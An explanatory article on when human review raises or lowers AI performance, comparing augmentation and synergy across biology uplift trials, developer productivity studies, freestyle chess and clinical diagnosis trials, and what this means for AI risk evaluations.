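# When a human in the loop lowers performance, and what that means for risk evaluations

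## Comparing a person, an AI and the two together

A human in the loop is a person who steers, checks or approves the work of an AI system. The person is usually there to catch the AI's mistakes, but on some tasks the AI scores higher alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that AI models alone scored 0.492 out of 1 on a hard molecular biology test, while people with little biology training who could use such models freely scored 0.253. Similar people with only the internet scored even lower.

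So the AI helped these people a good deal, but they would have done better by handing in its answers unchanged. Both facts matter to companies and governments judging whether an AI system could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Their trials often compare people with AI to people without it, and don't test what the AI can do alone.

### Three scores and two differences

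Take a single task with a single way of grading it. The person alone gets a score *H* without using AI. The AI alone gets a score *A*, with no human input after the instructions. The assisted person, who can use the AI in any way and makes the final decisions, gets a score *T*. Two differences between these scores come up throughout the research:

Augmentation = *T* − *H*

Synergy = *T* − (the higher of *H* and *A*)

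Augmentation is how much better the person performs with the AI than without it. Synergy is how much better the pair performs than its better member does alone, and it can be negative. Synergy is the harder test to pass because the pair has to beat its better member, and anyone who cared only about the score could rely on that member alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. Augmentation was +14 percentage points and synergy was −4. Augmentation is positive and synergy negative whenever the assisted person scores higher than the person alone but lower than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average across 106 experiments.

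When the AI is stronger, augmentation exceeds synergy by *A* − *H*, the AI's lead over the person (18 points in the hotel case). That lead grows as AI systems improve, so a large augmentation score may show only that the AI is very good, not that the person and the AI work well together.

The AI-alone score, *A*, also depends on elicitation, which is the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, time and computing budget. If researchers do this badly, *A* comes out too low and synergy looks greater than it is.

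### When a person reviews an AI's answers

In the simplest kind of teamwork, the AI answers each question and the person either keeps the answer or replaces it. The final answer can be right because the AI was right and the person left it alone, or because the AI was wrong and the person fixed it:

P(final answer right) = P(AI right) × P(person keeps it) + P(AI wrong) × P(person corrects it)

The keep rate is the share of the AI's right answers that the person keeps. The correction rate is the share of its wrong answers that the person replaces with the right one, so swapping one wrong answer for another doesn't count.

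Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and the person keeps 85% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. The pair's accuracy is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.805, or 80.5%, which is 9.5 percentage points below the AI alone. Over 1,000 questions, the AI gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The person fixes 40 of the wrong answers but throws out 135 of the right ones.

Under-reliance is rejecting AI output that is right, and over-reliance is accepting output that is wrong. In this example, under-reliance loses 13.5 points and the uncorrected mistakes lose 6, though public worry about AI tends to center on over-reliance.

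How many right answers can the reviewer afford to overturn? The pair matches the AI alone when the answers lost equal the answers gained:

P(AI right) × P(person overturns it) = P(AI wrong) × P(person corrects it)

Dividing both sides by P(AI right) gives the highest overturn rate at which the reviewer still breaks even. With a correction rate of 40% and an AI that is 60% accurate, this limit is 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.60, or about 27%. The table also lists the limit for more accurate AIs, beside the result for the reviewer above, who overturns 15% of right answers whatever the AI's accuracy.

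| AI alone | With this reviewer | Change, in points | Break-even overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67.0% | +7.0 | 27% |
| 90% | 80.5% | −9.5 | 4.4% |
| 98% | 84.1% | −13.9 | 0.8% |

The reviewer has the same judgment in each row. Their review raises accuracy when the AI alone is right up to about 73% of the time, and lowers it when the AI is more accurate than that. A more accurate AI leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to overturn, so the reviewer has to be better at telling them apart to avoid lowering accuracy. At 60% accuracy, a reviewer needs to be 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. At 90% the ratio is 9, and at 98% it is 49. A reviewer who corrected every mistake of a 98% accurate AI could overturn only about 2% of its right answers before the pair did worse than the AI alone.

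Real results are probably worse than those in the table, which assumes that the correction rate stays at 40%. A very good AI's remaining mistakes are likely to be on hard questions that a person will also struggle to answer correctly.

If this reviewer would score 50% without AI, augmentation doubles from 17 points in the top row to 34 in the bottom row, while synergy falls from +7 to −13.9. Someone who looked only at augmentation would conclude that the partnership was improving.

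The pair may do better than this arithmetic suggests if people get better at telling good AI answers from bad ones. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analyzed the studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' result and found tentative signs of higher synergy where participants were told the correct answer after each case. None of those studies deliberately varied the feedback, though, so some other difference between them may explain the result. The formula also covers only people who review the AI's answers, not those who give the AI information it couldn't have had or do a physical part of the job.

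### What a human-uplift trial measures

A human-uplift trial compares the scores of people with AI access to those of people without it on the same task. Researchers usually assign participants to the two groups at random, so that the groups should differ only in their access to AI. In trials about dangerous capabilities, the participants are often novices, meaning people with little or no training in the field, though each trial sets its own limit on prior training.

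For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run these trials and discussed 16 studies with them. Fifteen were randomized trials with at least an AI group and a control group. Biology was the most common subject, and seven were meant at least partly to gauge how AI might enable the worst kinds of misuse. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to almost 5,000, with a median of 110.

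In Zhang and colleagues' study, control participants could search the web and use other ordinary sources, but not language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). They had to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. This is a sensible baseline because a would-be attacker already has the internet, and the trial should measure what AI adds to it.

This design can measure only augmentation, which is the AI group's score minus the control group's score. It can't measure synergy because both groups consist of people, so the data don't show what the AI would have scored by itself. Researchers can measure this by adding an AI-alone arm, a group of runs in which the AI does the participants' task by itself and is graded the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested models on their own as well as people, which is how they could see that the models were ahead.

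There is a decent reason to leave out the AI-alone arm when an AI can only give advice. A person has to act on that advice, so the right thing to measure is how much further it gets them. Zhang and colleagues note that the results of Anthropic's own novice trials contributed to the company's decision in 2025 to put its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter safety rules.

The reasoning is weaker for agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out many steps with tools, such as running code, without a prompt from a person at each step. Agents make it necessary to distinguish two kinds of misuse. In assisted misuse, a person does harmful work and uses AI for advice or for parts of it. In autonomous misuse, a person sets a harmful goal and an agent does the work with little or no further input.

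A host giving a dinner for twenty guests can cook it with a professional chef on the phone, or hire a caterer and just tell them what time the guests will arrive. A trial of amateur cooks with and without the chef's phone number would show how much the calls help, but it would provide very little evidence about the caterer's food. If the cooks kept ignoring good advice, the caterer's dinner might be far better than any dinner in the trial.

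Assisted misuse depends on *T* and autonomous misuse depends on *A*. If synergy is zero or positive, *T* is at least as high as *A*, so a trial of assisted people also gives an upper limit on what the AI can do alone on that task. If synergy is negative, the AI alone may exceed that limit.

### When the AI slows the person down

"The person and the AI did badly together" can mean that the person lowered the AI's performance (*T* is below *A*) or that the AI lowered the person's (*T* is below *H*). In the first case, the score goes up when the AI works alone, and in the second, it goes up when the person works without the AI. In the biology result at the start of this section, people lowered the AI's score. In a trial of software developers by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, the AI lowered the developers' performance.

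In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, well-known software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed jobs their projects needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each job. Because the jobs were listed before the coin flip, having AI couldn't change what counted as a job. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

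Across 246 jobs, those done with AI took 19% longer than those done without it. A shorter time is better, so this is negative augmentation. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%.

Screen recordings show that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and any time they spent reading and testing suggestions they then discarded was wasted. They were also hard to help because they knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the jobs they knew best.

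The trial had no AI-alone arm, though Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution but left out the documentation and tests that these projects require. If the programmers alone were therefore better than the AI alone, synergy was negative by the same amount as augmentation.

This result applies to the tools of early 2025 and is now dated. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in time per task with AI was −18% (confidence interval −38% to +9%) for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and −4% (−15% to +9%) for the 47 new ones. Taken at face value, these numbers are compatible with a large speedup or a small slowdown.

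METR doesn't take these estimates at face value, because by then many developers were unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join, though lower pay probably played a part too, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. This removes the cases where AI helps most, so METR considers its estimates a probable lower bound on the speedup and thinks developers in early 2026 likely gained more from AI than they had a year before.

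Other methods give larger estimates but also have problems. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Participants in the first trial were so wrong about their own speed that there is good reason to distrust that figure. A third METR project used an AI judge to estimate how long the work in 5,305 coding-agent transcripts would have taken without AI. METR (2026) estimated time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times for seven of its own technical staff.

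METR dropped the no-AI group from its newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November. Every participant had the same programming task, eight hours and an AI model, and only the model differed. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This measures how much more the newer model helps than the older one. The study has no score for people alone or AI alone, so it can't show augmentation or synergy.

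## Chess teams of people and engines

A chess engine is a program that searches possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. Engines overtook the best human players around the turn of the century, but for some years afterwards a person with an engine could still beat an engine alone. The pair had positive synergy even though the AI was the stronger partner. The pair's lead then shrank until tournament results no longer clearly showed it, so people often cite chess as a case where the advantage was temporary.

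### From León to the freestyle tournaments

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. Afterwards he proposed "advanced chess," in which both players consult a chess engine but choose their own moves. He played the first such match in León, Spain, in June 1998, against Veselin Topalov, a grandmaster (the highest title in chess). Each player had an hour per game and could consult the engine Fritz 5. They tied 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov said the machine had canceled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Because both players had an engine, the match couldn't show whether a human with an engine was better than an engine alone.

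"Freestyle" chess made that comparison possible. Entrants could use any help they liked, or leave an engine to play unattended. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of these online tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first. Their US ratings were 1685 and 1398, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). In the final they won 2.5 to 1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from computers and a colleague rated above 2600. Without help, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent can expect to score about 0.3% of the points.

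Kasparov concluded that process mattered more than strength. As *AI in Chess* (2026) quotes him, a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

One tournament is weak evidence for such a broad rule. Four days before the final, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) had concluded nearly the opposite, that the strongest player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. The amateurs were also better prepared than one would expect from their ratings. In one win over Dobrov, they were still following Stephen's own analysis at move 17.

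There is better evidence that teams beat unattended engines in 2005. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two special-purpose machines called Hydra, with 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated before the quarter-finals. The only unattended engine to reach the quarter-finals lost to a grandmaster with a weaker computer.

### When the engines caught up

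The evidence was already less clear two years later, at the sixth tournament. About half of the 112 entrants in the main stage let their engines play automatically, according to *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007). The engine Rybka, running unattended on 32 processors, won that stage, and five of the ten finalists were engine-only. But *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that a team won the final and the 32-processor machine came sixth.

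*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an update of a 2010 study, compares the quality of moves instead of results. It uses Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013, to evaluate 850 freestyle performances from 2005–2008 and 849 performances by engines in computer-only events. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, but did slightly worse than the engines when ranked by average error. Both results are hard to interpret because the freestyle group includes entrants who left an engine to play alone, and many of the engines with the lowest errors had more time per game.

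The most useful count comes from *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel 2014), which covers a 30-player online event. In the first 18 rounds, teams played 96 games against unattended engines, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13, for 55.7% of the points. The teams had White, and so moved first, in 54 of those games. Weighting the two colors equally lowers their score to 54.4%, equivalent to a lead of about 30 rating points. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 60%, so the result is compatible with no advantage.

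Even this small lead may not have come from human judgment. Teams could run several computers at once, and Cryptic, a private engine with superior hardware, won four games against teams, lost four and drew 22. In 2017 the engine Zor won another freestyle event, the Ultimate Challenge, and the best team came third. Kasparov still said that year that a good operator with an engine could beat the top machines.

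The human contribution was therefore large enough to see in 2005 and hard to detect by about 2014. That date is approximate, because engines, hardware and operators varied from one entrant to the next. A proper test would run the same engine on the same hardware with and without a person. If results varied as much as they did in 2014, the test would need about 1,800 games for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point advantage.

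### What people added, and why it stopped helping

The 2005 winners described their method in Stephen and Cramton (2005), *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*. They used three ordinary PCs, mostly running the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they usually settled on three or fewer candidates, split the lines between them and compared the engines' evaluations. They also knew from long practice which kinds of positions each engine evaluated poorly, so they could choose which engine to trust when the evaluations differed.

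Comparing engines works best when they are about equally strong but have different weaknesses. Nickel notes that it mattered less between 2007 and 2010, when Rybka was well ahead of its rivals. It was back in use by 2014, but the engines kept improving and good ideas spread quickly between them. A free engine adopted the neural network approach of DeepMind's AlphaZero within months, and Stockfish added a neural network in 2020. These changes presumably left fewer weaknesses for a person to know about.

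Teams could also steer the game towards positions that engines misjudged. An engine searches a limited number of moves ahead, and a problem just beyond that limit doesn't affect its score for the position (players call this the horizon effect). In the 2005 quarter-finals, the unattended engine let its pawns get stuck on squares of the same color as its bishop, which restricted the bishop's movement. Its grandmaster opponent traded pieces until that weakness decided the endgame, more than 20 moves later.

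Faster computers and better engines pushed that limit further away. Nickel describes a 2014 game in which Erdogan Günes, teamed with engines, had a winning queen check that several of them scored as roughly equal. He trusted them and played something else. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find the win unaided, and about half a minute once someone had entered the next few moves by hand. Another engine, Houdini, ran for 80 minutes before its output gave even a hint of the win. A skeptical person could still have helped here, but would have saved only a few minutes of computing compared with running Stockfish unaided.

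Having a person manage the clock had both advantages and disadvantages. A person can spend extra time on critical positions, but running the software and weighing its output also takes time. An unattended engine plays its prepared opening moves at once, gains 15 seconds with each move and keeps calculating while the opponent thinks. It also can't click on the wrong square. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, lists games from the same event that were decided by mouse slips and wrongly entered moves, one of which allowed checkmate. Engine bugs also decided some games.

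The human advantage seems to have lasted longest in opening preparation. The teams scored 20 of their 24 wins over engines in 2014 with White, and Nickel concluded that they had almost no advantage if they gained nothing from the opening. But a person can do this work in advance and store it in an opening book, a file of prepared moves that an engine plays automatically. The operator of the 32-processor machine cited a better opening book as one reason for the machine's success in 2007.

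*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, distinguishes between people and machines that work together on a decision and those whose abilities combine over time, as when a player learns from an engine and later plays without it. The roles are reversed when a person prepares an opening book and the engine then plays alone.

### Whether chess skill helps the team

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) later tested Kasparov's idea that process matters more than strength on a larger scale. It followed 112 players through 3,281 tournaments between 2000 and 2017. The same people played ordinary chess, chess with an engine's help, and engine tournaments in which they only chose and tuned the program.

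In ordinary chess, a rating 183 points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with a chance of winning about 22 percentage points higher. In 905 engine-assisted games, this relationship almost disappeared. The engine's rating didn't predict results either, probably because everyone could get a good engine cheaply. Past success in assisted games did predict results, and one standard deviation more of it was associated with a chance of winning 7.6 percentage points higher. Krakowski and colleagues found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners, and ten of those 12 had studied computer science, data science or software engineering.

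This supports Kasparov on chess skill, but it doesn't measure synergy, because the study compares assisted people with each other and not with the same engine playing alone. A skilled operator might improve the engine's play, or might just interfere with it less than others do. The players also chose which tournaments to enter, and nobody could say exactly what the successful ones did differently.

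### Simulated partners

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) isolated one part of a centaur's job, deciding whose move to play. A centaur is a chess team made up of a person and an engine. Instead of a real person, the study used Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a strong amateur. Maia's partner was Leela, an engine that had learned only by playing itself. When the two proposed different moves, a "manager" picked one. Each team played 1,000 games against the engine Stockfish, scoring 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

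In the first experiment, the two partners were about equally strong. Maia scored 0.400 alone and Leela scored 0.352. Synergy here is the team's score minus 0.400, the higher of the two solo scores.

| Manager | Team score | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong engine, shallow search | 0.478 | +0.078 |
| Strong engine, best result at any depth | 0.501 | +0.102 |
| Network trained on game results | 0.544 | +0.144 |
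| Oracle that simulates the rest of the game | 0.799 | +0.400 |

At its deepest setting, the strong engine would have scored 0.942 if it had played the games itself, but it was only a moderately good manager. A likely reason is that it rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game, although weaker players had to play the later moves. The trained network did not receive the proposed moves as input, and it did better by learning which partner to rely on in which positions.

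Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired the same version of Maia with increasingly strong versions of Leela. Both practical managers still produced synergy at the smallest gap in strength, but neither did at the two larger ones. The oracle produced synergy at every gap, so some of Maia's proposed moves were still better than Leela's. These moves were concentrated in a few important positions, and the practical managers couldn't identify them reliably. This is the same difficulty as in the break-even formula, where a better AI leaves less room for wrong overrides. The oracle isn't a realistic target, though, because it could use the opponent's program to simulate its replies.

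In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade and colleagues set up two team versions of chess in which a powerful engine has to work with a much weaker one. Standard engines made poor partners because they choose moves without allowing for a weaker player's mistakes. Three new methods produced engines that did better in these team games than a top engine based on AlphaZero, despite being weaker at normal chess. So the AI that is best alone may not be the best one to give a person. However, the weaker partners in this study were also programs, and the games forced the strong engine to share the moves, whereas in a freestyle tournament it could play all of them.

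### Correspondence chess and the problem of draws

In correspondence chess, players have days to choose each move, and the main international federation doesn't forbid engines. Large winning margins used to be possible. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, and that its author won a North American event by a margin of nine as late as 1996. The great majority of top-level games are now draws.

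Faster chess shows the same trend. In Krakowski and colleagues' data, 39% of ordinary games were draws, compared with 54% of engine-assisted games and 77% of games between engines. At the 2014 freestyle event, 72.5% of games between two teams were draws.

Draws don't show that people no longer add anything, because a draw means only that neither side made a losing mistake. If good play from both sides leads to a draw, a person could keep finding slightly better moves without ever winning a game because of them. A player who draws 95% of their games can't score above 52.5%, however much they contribute.

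Some people in correspondence chess think humans still contribute. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, which centers on an interview with the American player Wolff Morrow, describes opening research as something players and engines do together. That fits the 2014 results, but the article also promotes a database of correspondence games that ChessBase sells.

### How far the comparison goes

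Chess is unusually well suited to an AI working alone. The rules are fixed, both sides see the whole position and each game ends with an exact score, so an engine can play itself millions of times and learn from the results. A person at the board knows almost nothing relevant that the engine doesn't. Krakowski and colleagues contrast this with the fragrance industry, where some perfumers kept a role after the industry adopted AI because the software couldn't smell the product. They add that in business, goals can conflict and past data may be scarce or out of date.

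People have used chess to argue for opposite conclusions about other work. In *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin (2018) reported the writer Gwern's prediction that no useful human–machine combination would last more than ten years. A commenter objected that games with limited options and full information don't generalize to everything people do. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen then shouldn't have generalized from such games either. The objection is a good reason not to apply the timetable from chess to other work, but a weaker reason to assume that a team's lead will last, since the lead in chess faded even though people had years to practice with their engines.

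This was also easy to see in chess because anyone could enter an unattended engine in a freestyle tournament. The events therefore had something close to an AI-alone arm from the start.

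## Doctors diagnosing with and without AI

Synergy should be more likely in medicine than in chess. A chess player and an engine see the same board, but a doctor can examine a patient, ask more questions and notice things that nobody has typed into a computer. Most trials remove this advantage, though, by giving the doctor and the AI the same written case. In these trials, doctors with AI have usually done better than doctors without it, but they haven't clearly beaten the AI alone.

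### GPT-4 and six difficult cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which took place at the end of 2023, when many doctors had barely used a chatbot. The trial included 50 US doctors, 24 of them still in specialist training. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

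The doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases, each a summary of a real patient's history, examination and laboratory results. The cases had never been made public, so GPT-4 couldn't have learned the answers in training. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps, such as further tests. Graders scored every part without knowing who or what had written the answer.

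Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to +8 points, so GPT-4 may not have helped. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. On these medians, augmentation (the gain over doctors alone) was +2 points, and synergy (the gain over whichever did better alone, here GPT-4) was −16.

The AI-alone score comes from only 18 answers, three for each case, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over unassisted doctors runs from 2 to 30 points. The comparison also favored the AI because the researchers refined their prompt over several attempts and always gave GPT-4 the whole case. The doctors could ask it whatever they liked but had no training in how to ask, and 9 of the 25 had used such a model at most once before.

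Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors might do better with training in prompting, or with software that supplies a good prompt. Doctors may also have stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial didn't test any of these possibilities, as the review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) points out.

### Decisions about treatment

The same group ran a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), on deciding what to do for a patient rather than on diagnosis. These decisions often have no single right answer. For example, a doctor who finds a 2-centimeter lump in the lung might order an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to return for follow-up, but only repeat scans for one who doesn't have long to live. Ninety-two doctors worked on five cases, receiving the information in stages,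 as they would in a hospital.

Here GPT-4 did help. Doctors who had it scored 43.0% and those without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the assisted doctors. The confidence interval for that comparison runs from 7 points in the doctors' favor to 9 in the AI's, so either could have a modest lead.

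GPT-4 outscored unassisted doctors by about 8 points on these cases and 18 in the diagnosis trial, so ignoring its advice would lower an assisted doctor's score less on these cases. The scoring may also explain part of the doctors' gain. Graders gave credit for good suggestions and didn't deduct points for bad ones, which rewards longer answers. Adjusting for length reduces the gain to 3.7 points.

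### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

Poor prompting can't explain every disappointing result. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists saw the AI's predictions without having to prompt it, but their performance still didn't improve on average.

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's authors, gave more detail in a talk summarized in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The study covered 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure and 90% on another. Its predictions helped most when the AI was confident and the radiologist wasn't. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its prediction made the radiologists less accurate.

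Agarwal and colleagues attribute the missing gains to two mistakes. Radiologists give the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treat it as statistically independent of their own opinion, even though both are based largely on the same evidence.

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist then puts the chance at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the AI's estimate is 90%, or 9 to 1. Both opinions come from the same X-ray, so they aren't independent evidence. If the AI's estimate already reflects everything the radiologist saw, the radiologist's opinion adds nothing and the right answer is 90%. A radiologist who treated the two opinions as independent would multiply the odds and get 36 to 1, or 97%. One who also gave the AI's evidence only half its proper weight would use the square root of its odds, 3 to 1, and get 12 to 1, or 92%.

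The table repeats this calculation for an undecided AI and for one that disagrees. The radiologist's own estimate is 80% in every row.

| AI's prediction | Right answer | Radiologist treats it as independent | Radiologist also gives it half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 31% | 57% |

When the radiologist and the AI agree, the two mistakes partly cancel out. When they disagree, both mistakes keep the radiologist too close to their first opinion. In the bottom row, a radiologist who makes both mistakes still thinks pneumonia is more likely than not, when the correct probability is 10%. An uncertain prediction from the AI should also make this radiologist much less sure, but it has no effect. The example doesn't explain why uncertain predictions made radiologists perform worse in the experiment.

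It also assumes that the radiologist has no information the AI lacks, which is often false. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists performed better when given contextual information that the AI didn't have. That is a good reason to keep radiologists involved, though not necessarily on every case. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and leaving the rest to radiologists, who would see the AI's prediction only when they were unsure.

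### Changing the workflow

If doctors use AI badly on their own, a more structured process might help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this with 70 doctors in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, using the cases and scoring from the 2023 diagnosis trial. They set up a version of GPT-4 that analyzed each case, compared its analysis with the doctor's, and summarized where the two agreed and disagreed. The doctors pasted in the whole case, so they didn't have to work out what to ask. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first.

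Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, which wasn't significantly different from either assisted group. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to the new system, because the AI alone and doctors without AI each scored about the same in both studies. That is plausible, but the new trial tested different doctors a year later, and more of them were used to chatbots.

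According to the preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the 75% is what doctors scored on their first answers, before they saw the AI's opinion. It didn't come from a separate control group. The same doctors then got a second look at each case along with the AI's advice, and the second look alone might have raised their scores a little.

Whether the doctor or the AI went first made no significant difference to the total score, but doctors did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first. One possible reason is that when the doctor went first, the doctor's answers influenced the AI, making its analysis less useful as a check. The AI had been told to analyze the case independently, but it could see those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when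 it hadn't.

People assisted by a newer model still diagnosed less accurately than the model alone. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on kidney cases with 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. Their top three diagnoses included the right one 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the control group and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

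In this trial, under-reliance on AI advice led to far more wrong answers than over-reliance did. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor corrected only 85 of those answers. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion.

The AI group's first answers were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the control group. Perhaps these doctors tried less hard because they knew a suggestion was coming. Comparing their answers before and after the suggestion would have shown a gain of 32 points, but comparing the two groups shows a gain of 20. The same problem could affect Everett and colleagues' 75%, though that figure is very close to the control group's score in the 2023 trial.

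The table also includes a study by McDuff and colleagues (2025), in which 20 doctors worked on 302 difficult published cases with or without a Google model. Its row gives the share of cases where a list of up to ten diagnoses included the right one, as reported in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026).

| Trial | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone | Augmentation | Synergy |
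|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | +2 | −16 |
| Same group, treatment | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | +7.3 | −0.7 |
| McDuff and colleagues | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | +7.3 | −7.4 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | +10 | −2 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | +7 | −5 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | +20.3 | −19.6 |

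Augmentation is positive in every row, but synergy is never positive. The trial with the largest augmentation also has the most negative synergy. The trials used different scoring, so the sizes of the numbers can't be compared across rows, and some of the differences are too small to distinguish from zero.

### Training the doctors

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial in Pakistan of 60 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Doctors with AI scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points, according to Bentegeac and colleagues.

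This is a much bigger gain than in the 2023 trial, and Bentegeac and colleagues take it as support for the idea that preparation matters. It's weak support, because all 60 doctors had the training. With no untrained group for comparison, the trial measured only the effect of giving trained doctors access to AI. The low score without AI also left more room for improvement.

AI training doesn't seem to protect doctors from bad advice. Another trial by the same researchers, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compared trained doctors who received some wrong AI recommendations with others who received only error-free ones. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those with flawed advice scored about 14 points lower, although they were free to ignore it.

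That seems to conflict with the kidney trial, where wrong suggestions misled almost nobody, but both results can be right. GPT-5's own mistakes probably fell mostly on cases the doctors were already getting wrong, so they had few chances to turn right answers into wrong ones. Errors chosen by researchers can fall on cases a doctor would otherwise have solved. Encouraging doctors to trust AI more would lead them to accept more of its good advice, but also more of its bad advice unless they got better at telling the two apart.

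### AI support in working clinics

Some evidence suggests that AI support helps in real care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports on AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool checks clinicians' notes and decisions for possible mistakes and appears only when it finds one. Across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors where clinicians had the tool.

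OpenAI co-wrote the study, and fewer errors don't necessarily mean healthier patients. Still, the study's size and setting make it valuable alongside trials with five or six written cases. The clinician does the work and the AI checks it, which reverses the usual arrangement. Clinicians who already have the right answer will often see no suggestion, so they have fewer chances to switch to a wrong one.

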